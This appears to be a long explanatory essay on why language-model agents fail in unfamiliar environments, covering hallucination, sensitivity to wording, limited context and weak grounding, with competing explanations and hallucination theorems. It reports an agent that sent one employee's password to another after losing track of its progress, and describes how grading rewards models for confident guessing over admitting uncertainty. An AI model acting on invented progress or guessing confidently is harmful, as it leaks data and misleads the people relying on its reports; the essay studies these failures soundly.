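# Why language-model agents fail in unfamiliar environments: hallucination, sensitivity to wording, limited context and weak grounding

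## How a language-model agent works and the four ways it goes wrong

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and continues it, one likely piece at a time. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with an environment, which is whatever the agent can act on. The model reads an observation (a web page, the output of a command, a camera image), picks an action, and reads the result. The ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, formats the observations, stores the record and carries out the actions. Agents of this kind now write software, operate websites, play games, manage simulated businesses and steer robots.

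In unfamiliar environments four weaknesses turn up again and again. Agents act on things that are not there. They behave differently when somebody rewords an instruction. They lose track of long tasks. And their words can fail to match what exists or what they are able to do. One household robot can show all four. Its owner tells it to put the knives in the dishwasher, and the kitchen has no dishwasher. (The example comes from *HEAL* (2025), by Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, who studied invented objects in robot plans.)

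### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works, and most other agents have the same parts. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a few facts about the surroundings such as the current folder, and the user's request. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words stored as integers. Images become tokens too. The model produces new tokens, which software converts back into text. That text is either a message to the user or a request for an action, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a request, the scaffold carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no further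 request.

In the kitchen, the prompt would hold the owner's instruction, a list of moves such as "open", "pick up" and "place", and a description of the room. The model writes "open drawer 1". Lower-level software moves the arm, and the scaffold adds to the record that drawer 1 is open and contains two knives.

Codex sends the full record with every call because the model keeps nothing of the task between calls. The agent's memory is the text the scaffold gives the model, and that text grows with every step. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent might fill this window by making hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Once the record passes a set length, Codex therefore replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction.

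Many scaffolds also have the model write a line of reasoning before each action, a pattern called ReAct. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, still calls it the dominant scaffold.

### What the model reads in place of the world

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information. Four symbols are enough here. The state sₜ is how the environment really is at step t: where every knife lies, which drawers are open, what is behind the cupboard doors. The observation oₜ is the part of this that reaches the agent. The action aₜ is what the agent does. The history hₜ is the record so far:

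hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The model supplies the policy, π(aₜ | hₜ), which is the probability of each possible action given the history. The environment then moves from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁, depending on the action, and produces a new observation, oₜ₊₁. This transition can be partly random. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe a command to turn off the lights that works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves them on because of a network fault. An agent that assumes success without checking the next observation will be wrong one time in ten.

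The policy does not include the state sₜ. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives two reasons for this, using the example of an agent working in a company's computer systems. The full state is too big to write into a prompt, and the agent cannot access much of it. When the agent changes a customer record, it gets back a success message or an error, but never the database itself.

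In a kitchen, likewise, the camera shows the fronts of the drawers but not their contents. In the *HEAL* experiments, the planning model usually didn't receive the image at all, because a separate perception module first turned the scene into a list of objects with their current and possible states. The history may then be reduced too. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a paper on robots that recover from failed actions, writes this as m = f(h), where f can truncate the history, summarise it or retrieve parts of it. So the model plans from a processed record of partial descriptions. A mistake in the description can produce the same bad action as a mistake by the model, which is one reason people disagree about where these failures come from.

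### Four failures in one kitchen

An agent hallucinates when it says or does something that assumes a falsehood about the environment, the task or its own history. For example, the robot may plan to go to a dishwasher that isn't there, open the door and place the knives in the rack. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that if the lower-level software tries to carry out this plan, the robot could leave sharp knives in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

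Many bad actions are not hallucinations. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, a test built to provoke hallucination in agents, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) classify clicking a button that does not exist as a hallucination, but going to the wrong web page as an ordinary error. They judge an action against the model's instructions, history and current observation. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, judge it against a "reference world". The test's designer must specify this world, the part of it the model can view, and a rule for which source wins when two conflict. They point out that a fixed answer sheet does not work for agents, because whether "the agent can see object X" is true may depend on whether the agent has already picked up a lamp or opened a door.

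The two definitions mostly agree, but they can differ when the perception module mislabels an object, such as listing the oven as a dishwasher. A plan to open the "dishwasher" is then faithful to everything the model read, even though the room has an oven there. The model has not hallucinated under the *MIRAGE-Bench* definition. The answer under Liu and colleagues' definition depends on whether the designer took the room or the list as the reference. Anyone deciding whether to replace the model or the camera software needs to know whether hallucination was judged against the room or the list.

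An agent is sensitive to wording if it behaves differently when someone rephrases an instruction or observation without changing its meaning. For example, the robot might correctly report that there is no dishwasher when told to put the knives in the dishwasher, but carry the same knives to the laundry room when told to "load the washer". A person standing in the kitchen would probably take both as the same request, though "washer" can also mean a washing machine. This weakness is hard to measure because the paraphrase has to keep the meaning the same, and many change it slightly.

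Limited context also causes failures. Suppose the owner now asks the robot to collect every knife in a kitchen with thirty drawers. By the twentieth drawer, the earliest entries have dropped out of the context window, or a summary has reduced them to "checked several drawers", so the robot opens drawer 2 again. This can happen even before the window is full. Albayaydh and colleagues describe web agents that lost track of a long task although the relevant information was still in the prompt.

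Grounding is the match between the words a model uses and the objects, actions and rules of its environment. It is weak when, for example, a robot proposes to gather six knives in one grasp but its gripper can hold only one. The knives are real and the goal is sensible, but the proposed action is impossible. Designers of text environments can reduce this problem by giving the agent a list of admissible actions at each step, which *EnvRL* (2026) describes as typical, but a robot in a kitchen has no such list.

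### How one failure brings on another

The six-knife grasp could also be classed as a hallucination about the gripper, and such overlaps are common. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues renamed the objects in the scene list, changing "washing machine" to "washer", for example, and counted a hallucination whenever a model used the old name. They interpreted these errors as cases where the model had recognised that both names meant the same object but had failed to use one consistently. Such an output counts as an invented object under the scoring rule, but it is caused by a change in wording, and it leads to a grounding error because the software that receives it will look for a name that is not on the list.

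One failure can also cause another. Zhang and colleagues traced an agent that had to message several employees of a simulated software company about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, the agent tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but it made a grounding error about the rules of the interface by adding the name to a click command that takes only the button's number. The page didn't change, and the next observation showed this. The agent still acted as though it had opened Mark's conversation, a hallucination about its own progress, and sent Mark's password to Mike.

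Lost history can do similar damage in a physical task. A Chinese news report on the simulated robot contest RoboColiseum, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a test in which a robot had to put a block into a box. With its full scaffold, the system succeeded in all four layouts. Without the history, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept trying the same failed placement. Four layouts is a tiny sample, but the behaviour is consistent with how the loop works, since an agent with no record of its last attempt is likely to respond to the same observation with the same action. Lin and colleagues list vaguely worded goals and the misuse of long contexts among eighteen causes of hallucination in agents.

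These failures can all occur in the same kitchen. The owner says "load the washer", and the robot takes this to mean a machine that isn't in the room and searches for it. Each failed search adds to the record, until the first observation, which listed every appliance, no longer fits in the context window. After that, nothing in the prompt shows that the machine isn't there. Someone counting errors would record a single hallucination, though a clearer instruction, a longer window or a better summary might each have prevented it. To find out which would have, an experimenter has to change one of these and keep the others fixed.

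### Three kinds of agent

Text and software agents operate entirely on a computer. They observe text or screenshots and act through commands, clicks or lines of code. Examples include Codex and agents that play text games or shop on simulated websites.

A general model can also control a robot without special training for that robot's body. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares the robot to a calculator or web browser, as another tool for a model running in a data centre. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had models set the forces on individual joints, write controller programs in Python, or send instructions to a pretrained policy, a separate network that turns simple commands into coordinated movement. The same model could look weak or strong depending on which method it had to use.

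A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Google's RT-2, from 2023, was the first, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Google took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to output the gripper's position and rotation as a string of numbers. Such a VLA doesn't write a plan that mentions a dishwasher, so if it assumes there is one, the only sign is where the arm goes.

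VLAs and general models used to be easy to tell apart. Google's 2022 SayCan system used a language model to break a job into steps, such as fetching a rag, and left every movement to other software. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions itself, though it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. Berman and colleagues combined the two types, using general models to accept or override the movements a VLA proposed.

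### What makes an environment new

An environment is new to an agent if at least one of its layout, rules, objects and interface was missing from the model's training. Some differences are harder to handle than others. For example, a kitchen with the drawers on the other side has only a new layout, while one where the drawers open by voice command has new rules.

It is hard to be sure a task is new to a model, because models have read so much. Berman and colleagues noted that textbook control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, appear often in training text, so they added a pinball-like game of their own invention, TwinFlipper, which no model could have met before. The testing firm Artificial Analysis took a different approach in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which used a simulated robot. Each model got five practice episodes per task and kept only the notes and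 code it had written. It was then tested on ten scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. Because the robot and the type of task stayed the same, this was a milder test than putting an agent in a world with unknown rules. Some tasks were still hard. When models had to put a dish into a dishwasher that was present in the scene, five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 episodes.

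### Where the four weaknesses come from

The list of four failures dates from the first wave of agents, in 2022 and 2023. The SayCan paper had "grounding" in its title. In June 2023, Lilian Weng (2023) closed a widely read essay on language-model agents with three limitations: finite context, trouble with long-term planning, and the unreliability of natural language as the interface between the model and its tools. By unreliability, Weng meant that models made formatting errors or refused an instruction, so much of the code in early agents parsed their output. This differs slightly from sensitivity to wording. Reflexion, one of the methods the essay covers, also used "hallucination" in a narrower sense, to mean a run of identical actions that kept producing the same observation. Today that might be classed as losing track.

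In AutoGPT, the best-known demonstration of that year, the model's prompt listed a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words and included an instruction to save anything important to a file immediately. Models have changed greatly since then. In the humanoid tests of November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general language model, completed 61 of 100 episodes, including all those that required playing a melody on a toy piano.

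## Four explanations of why these agents fail

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why a robot might plan to open a dishwasher in a kitchen without one. The limits explanation is that the model itself is at fault, because it learned to predict text, and text does not connect the word "dishwasher" to anything in a room. The interface explanation is that the scaffold never gave the model a usable description of the room. According to the training explanation, the model learned from plenty of writing about kitchens but very little practice at opening doors. According to the consistency explanation, the same robot may get the job right on most mornings, so an average score hides the problem.

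These explanations overlap, and several of their proponents accept part of another one. But they lead to different next steps. A team with a failing agent has to decide whether to attach a plan checker, rewrite the observations, pay for more training, or rerun the test to see whether the failure recurs.

### Words defined by other words

The oldest version of the limits explanation predates language models by decades. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a suitably organised system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for intelligent action. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad answered in 1990 with the symbol grounding problem. As quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024), he asked how the interpretation of a formal symbol system can be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compared the problem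 to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words and never to the things they refer to.

Harnad's proposed solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, was for a small set of elementary symbols to get their meaning from the senses. Iconic representations resemble the sensory input and let a system tell one input from another. Categorical representations keep only the features that members of a category share, which lets the system identify what an input is. Other symbols get their meaning from combinations of the elementary ones. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

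People often confuse Harnad's symbol grounding problem with John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a person follows a rulebook and produces fluent Chinese replies without understanding any of them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, while Harnad criticized only symbolic AI and wanted neural networks to be part of the solution. The two arguments also differ on whether giving a robot sensors would help. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) discusses a version of Searle's argument in which the whole system still doesn't understand Chinese even with sensory organs added. By contrast, *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) argues that a robot's sensors and effectors can causally connect its symbols to things in the outside world.

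Engineers can set aside Searle's version of the grounding problem because it makes no difference to how a robot behaves. Harnad's version matters to them because it implies that a system that has only text will make mistakes about the things text refers to, and that connecting it to senses should help. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies the problem to systems built on statistical association, arguing that if their representations connect only to one another, apt output shows that they match patterns well, but the reader still supplies the meaning.

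### The octopus on the telegraph line

Two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, aimed the argument directly at language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). It has four steps:

1. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks, sounds or bytes.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents. It consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to achieve. Intents concern things outside language, such as getting somebody to open a window.
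3. A model that learns only by predicting text receives the expressions and never the intents.
4. The expressions alone don't contain enough information to recover the pairs.

So a model with only this training cannot learn meaning. Most of the dispute is about step 4, which Bender and Koller support with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and in time can predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

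The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it, and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, so it can only reply with vague encouragement. Later, a bear chases A, who asks what to do with a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Current language models answer the bear message sensibly. Bender and Koller's defenders can fairly reply that the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had read only two people's chat. But then the argument no longer supports the forecast that text-trained models will fail at ordinary requests, only that they will fail when they meet a thing or a rule that nobody has written about, such as the catapult. Unfamiliar environments contain many of these.

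Bender and Koller also limited their conclusion to systems trained on form alone. They granted that a system might learn meaning if its data also represented what the speakers were talking about. Developers now train models on images and on whether the code a model wrote ran. Step 3 is false for such a model, so the argument doesn't show whether it learns meaning.

### Proposing a plan and checking it

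Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that language models have limits, but his argument doesn't depend on claims about meaning. In his field, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal state. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model can suggest such plans but can't verify them, including its own. One of their reasons is that a model takes the same time on each token however hard the question is, while some questions need an unbounded amount of computation.

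Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan. A model may know what every step of a job involves and still put the steps in an order where one undoes another. This error goes unnoticed in a wedding plan that is never carried out, but it shows up in Blocksworld, a standard test in which a program has to restack blocks. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 such problems. When the experimenters gave the objects and actions misleading names, it solved none, although renaming makes no difference to conventional planning software. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were retrieving roughly similar plans from memory.

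They also asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour, and found it as bad at judging colourings as at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

In LLM-Modulo, the design they draw from this, the model reads the problem and proposes a plan, which a bank of separate software critics then checks. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether each action is possible at that point in the plan, or whether a trip fits the budget. Soft critics assess style and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model writes another plan, until one passes every hard critic. In the kitchen, a critic with a list of the appliances would reject "open dishwasher" and return the reason.

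The loop returns only plans that satisfy the critics' rules, but it may fail to find a plan even when one exists. With a plan validator as the critic, success in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. With the misleading names, it reached only about 10% because the model rarely proposed a valid plan.

The guarantee depends on someone having written the rules. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the model draft them and a human expert correct them once for each domain, or that a simulator do the checking. That seems practical for a warehouse, but much less so for the case at issue here, a robot that enters a different home every day.

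The paper's title is also out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner in the comparison. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231. In four of the eight domains, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the underlying puzzle anyway, but in the other four it solved only seven fewer tasks in total after the renaming.

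So the best models can plan. The narrower claim about guarantees still holds, since Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator and discarded the invalid ones. Their prompts also contained the complete formal rules of each domain. An agent in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such rules, so it could plan very well from a wrong idea of the kitchen.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, offers an explanation for the improvement. It describes the newer reasoning models as language models trained further on problems that a verifier helped to prepare. On this account, the verifier has moved from the agent's loop into the training. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (2025) summarises Kambhampati's view that such training turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory. It is hard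 to say what would count against this view except success on tasks quite unlike those in training.

### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, draws the most drastic conclusion, that agents should be built on something other than language models. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent built around a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action. The agent tries sequences of actions inside this model, scores the predicted outcomes, and carries out the sequence that scores best. The model predicts an abstract summary of the scene and leaves out details such as the glint on each knife, which are unpredictable and don't matter to the plan.

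LeCun criticizes language models partly for the data they learn from. He has argued in talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest text collections contain. He also argues that small errors accumulate as a model writes one token after another. Other researchers on this side offer proofs that hallucination is unavoidable, or cite tests that reward guessing.

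LeCun and Kambhampati agree that something has to test an action before the agent takes it. Kambhampati would have people write the test with a model's help, while LeCun would have a network learn it from watching the world. If LeCun is right, vision and interaction help only when they train the right kind of system. Kambhampati and colleagues are equally doubtful that images alone would help. They ask whether someone who can complete sentences becomes better at reasoning by learning to complete dance moves.

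### What the model gets to read

The rise to 82% in Blocksworld can also support the opposing view. No model in that paper scored above 59% on its own, and the gain came from software around the model. If a failure disappears when only that software changes, a limit built into the model can't be the whole explanation.

Professional agent builders tend to reason this way. The fullest statement of this view is Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from the company that makes Claude. It is mainly about how to arrange the prompt so that the model is most likely to behave as the builder wants. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* traces the term "context engineering" to the prompt engineer Riley Goodside in early 2023. The term resurfaced in the summer of 2025, when its users included Shopify's chief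 executive, Tobi Lütke.

Anthropic points out that in a transformer, the network design behind these models, every token can relate to every other, so doubling the length of the record quadruples the number of pairs. Training text also contains more short passages than long ones, so models get less practice with distant connections. Anthropic concludes that each added token uses up some of a limited "attention budget", and that builders should look for the smallest set of tokens that contains the information the task needs.

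Instructions should be specific enough to guide the model without trying to script every case. Tools shouldn't overlap, because an agent can't be expected to choose the right one if a human engineer can't. Instead of loading every document at the start, the agent can keep a list of file names and open each file when it needs it. For long jobs, it can write notes outside the prompt or hand a search to a second agent that returns a short summary. An instance of Claude playing Pokémon kept maps and running tallies in such notes over thousands of steps, and read them after each context reset.

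Other builders follow similar practices. *Context Engineering*, an online guide, lists those of the agent company Manus, which include using files as memory, keeping a to-do list that the agent rereads, and leaving failed actions in the record. The last practice would have helped the simulated robot that lost its history and kept repeating the same failed placement. *Capable Isn't Reliable* (2026), from the investment firm Team8, reports that AI laboratories and agent platforms now attribute part of their gains to improvements in the scaffold. The publishers of all these sources have something to sell. Anthropic's guide gives advice and examples with hardly any measurements, so it is better evidence of what builders believe than of how much each technique helps.

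Builders can answer the limits explanation by arguing that many supposed failures of understanding are failures of description. The planner whose list mislabelled the oven did what a person with the same list would do. This answer is weaker when the prompt contained the correct information, as it did for the agent that sent a password to the wrong employee. Anthropic would attribute such errors to the attention budget, because the relevant line competes with too many others. But Anthropic also says that this scarcity of attention comes from the architecture and the training data, which partly supports both rival explanations.

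Anthropic says that smarter models need less prescriptive engineering, and it continues to advise doing the simplest thing that works. But it expects irrelevant material to cause problems in context windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

### Learning from what happened

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton accept much of the case against learning from text. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They write that an agent that only imitates people will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their example is an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits. People got past such ideas by making predictions and seeing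 them fail.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is a different source of data. Today an expert often rates a model's answer before anyone acts on it, which they call prejudgement. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by someone who baked and ate the cake instead of by an expert who only read the recipe. With grounded rewards, an agent can find methods that an expert would have rated poorly. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, to act through sensors and machines as well as text, and to plan with a learned model of what their actions do.

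Their main illustration is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The kitchen equivalent would be a robot that has tried to load dishwashers in ten thousand homes. Some of those homes would have had no dishwasher, and the robot would have received no reward there for acting as if there were one.

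This view has an answer to Kambhampati's point about fixed time per token. Silver and Sutton note that a model can add tokens to its own context before it answers, and can in principle run any algorithm that way. Like LeCun, they want a world model, but they think existing technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Hand-built scaffolds, such as a rule about when an agent should write notes, encode human insight. Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson" held that methods that build in human insight eventually lose to methods that rely on computation and learning, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* recounts.

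The planning results give the training explanation some support. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement likely came from training on problems that require reasoning. Using plan validators in training may bring further gains. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) observes that most researchers use them to filter or repair finished plans, and rarely as a training signal. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, was raising about a billion dollars in its first round.

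It is unclear how far the AlphaProof example applies to kitchens. A proof checker is fast, unambiguous and harmless to consult, while feedback from ten thousand real homes would be slow and ambiguous, and collecting it could do harm. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered simulations with precise rewards but didn't extend to open-ended reality, and that physical experience takes time to collect. Kambhampati and colleagues add that simulators often let an agent undo almost any mistake and try again, but a robot can't undo dropping a real glass.

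What counts as learning is also ambiguous. Silver and Sutton say a system may adapt by changing its network's weights or by using feedback held in its context. By that definition, an agent that reads its notes from earlier attempts is learning from experience, but those notes are also part of the scaffold. If an agent improves after five practice rounds, the result may therefore support both the training explanation and the interface explanation, unless someone also tests the agent without its notes.

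### Eighty out of a hundred

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two robots each complete 80 of 100 kitchen jobs every day. One always fails the same 20, all involving glass, while the other fails a different 20 each day. Both get the same score, but the first robot's owner can keep it away from glass, while the second's owner has to supervise every job.

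Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton make this complaint in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they divide reliability into four properties. A reliable agent gives the same result when a task is repeated, copes with faults and reworded instructions, states confidence that matches its success, and does limited harm when it makes mistakes. They argue that none of these properties follows automatically from a higher success rate. In their measurements of 15 models, reliability improved much less than success did.

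A good enough model could eventually be reliable too, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but say it means little in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep devising harder ones. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent doing unsupervised, high-stakes work would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before consistency stopped mattering. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

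In the same post, the group considers how they could be wrong. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They doubt that it will, but they leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve every property together or whether each will need separate, painstaking work. Confidence estimates have improved noticeably in recent models, which suggests that developers can train for these properties when they choose to. The group also used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, and they say that others could give different results. The training and interface explanations therefore both remain possible.

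Unlike the others, the consistency explanation describes how failures are distributed and does less to explain why the robot came up with a dishwasher at all. Rabanser and colleagues do mention some sources of variation, such as rounding differences on busy servers, which can change a model's output even with deliberate randomness turned off. One changed word can lead an agent to a different drawer, which changes every later observation. Greater consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues note that a tool for generating ideas should vary its output, and that an agent in training may need to explore.

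### Where the predictions part

Few of these researchers have stated what they expect for each of the four weaknesses, so most entries in the table are inferences from their arguments. The rows marked "neither" show the pattern of failures expected across many tasks when an agent's model and scaffold stay the same.

The four explanations make more clearly different predictions about new environments than about familiar ones. Nearly everyone expects a better model to hallucinate less in familiar settings, so a falling average there does little to distinguish the explanations. In a new environment, if the same model stops failing once it receives a complete description, that supports the interface explanation. If it still fails with the description, but a model trained on the results of actions succeeds, that supports the training explanation. Failures that persist after both changes favour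 the limits explanation if they recur on the same tasks, and the consistency explanation if they come and go between identical runs.

| Weakness | What improves | Limits | Interface | Training | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Model | Falls in familiar settings, persists in new ones | Persists while observations omit the relevant fact | Falls, most of all after training on action | Average falls, but some repeat runs still go wrong |
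| | Scaffold | Outside checks block false plans; the model still proposes them | Falls sharply | Falls for now; later models need the help less | Falls on average; variation remains unless builders target it |
| | Neither | Gathers around things nobody has written about | Gathers where descriptions are incomplete or wrong | Gathers where the setting differs from training | Appears in some runs of a task and not in others |
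| Sensitivity to wording | Model | Unfamiliar names still cause errors | Vague instructions still cause errors | Shrinks as rewards depend on results | Shrinks more slowly than average success rises |
| | Scaffold | Checks catch bad results, not the sensitivity itself | Shrinks with clearer instructions and tool names | Shrinks a little | Shrinks if builders test many phrasings |
| | Neither | Worst when words lose their usual associations | Worst when an instruction has several readings | Worst for phrasings far from training | Equivalent phrasings succeed at different rates |
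| Limited context | Model | Mistakes still accumulate over long tasks | Larger windows help, but clutter still hurts | Agents learn to manage their own records | Longest success grows faster than dependable length |
| | Scaffold | Step-by-step checks help more than extra memory | Notes and selective retrieval bring large gains | Gains now, smaller with later models | Longer tasks on average, with uneven results |
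| | Neither | Failure rises with the number of steps | Failure rises with the amount of irrelevant text | Failure rises beyond the task lengths in training | The same long task ends differently on each run |
| Weak grounding | Model | More text helps little; Harnad would expect senses to help | Little gain until the agent can see which actions are possible | Large gain from learning what actions do | The agent acts correctly more often, but not every time |
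| | Scaffold | Impossible actions stop only where someone has supplied the rules | Large gain from action lists and clear error messages | Useful until the agent learns the rules itself | Fewer errors, with no assurance on any single run |
| | Neither | Errors persist however much the agent practises | Errors follow unstated rules and poor feedback | Errors follow actions missing from training | The same action is right on one run and wrong on the next |

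## What agents invent, and whether they can recognise an impossible task

A robot that plans to open a dishwasher that isn't there may have misread the list of appliances. It may have read the list correctly but later lost track of it, or of what its own actions had changed. Or it may have had the right information and planned anyway, because it doesn't tell people when a task is impossible. A better camera would help with misreading, and a better record would help with losing track, but neither would make the robot report an impossible task.

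### Why a model guesses

The best-developed theory of hallucination is about chatbots answering factual questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess at hard exam questions. A fuller version appeared in Nature in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The theory attributes hallucination partly to how models learn from text and partly to how developers grade them afterwards.

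Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this step produces false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof compares making a true statement with recognising one. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and use the model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model would produce it with probability greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then

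g ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here g is the share of the model's own statements that are false, c is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text, and training tends to keep it small.

Suppose the text never gives a person's birthday and the model always names a date. The model can only tell right dates from wrong ones by chance, so c is one half, and 364 dates are wrong while one is right. The formula gives g ≥ 1 − 1/364 − δ, so the model is almost always wrong, as anyone naming a random date would be.

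Kalai and colleagues also show that, for facts with no pattern behind them, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a model that has had only this training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and noted that later training lowers the error rate by making the model's probabilities match the text less well.

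Grading also encourages models to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a model that is right with probability p gains by guessing only when p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three-quarters wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, it still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

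The kitchen robot's list of appliances is in its prompt, so it doesn't have to recall an obscure fact like a birthday, and the first part of the theory has little to do with it. The part about grading applies better. If developers reward an agent only for finished tasks, and every task in training can be finished, the agent never gains anything by reporting that a task is impossible.

### An impossibility theorem and what it leaves open

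Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no language model can be entirely free of hallucination. Their proof assumes a simplified world where every prompt s has exactly one correct answer, f(s), which some computer program could calculate. A model hallucinates in this world if, however long it trains, its answer to at least one prompt differs from f(s).

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The models in any set that a program could list can be numbered, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If the correct answers f are chosen so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on, every model is wrong at least once. If each f(sᵢ) differs from the answers that all the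 models from h₀ to hᵢ give to sᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The models learn only from pairs of prompts and answers, and they must eventually give an answer. Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem doesn't cover models with outside help such as a database. Most importantly, the correct answers can follow any computable rule, including one constructed to contradict the models on the list, though real environments such as kitchens aren't arranged that way.

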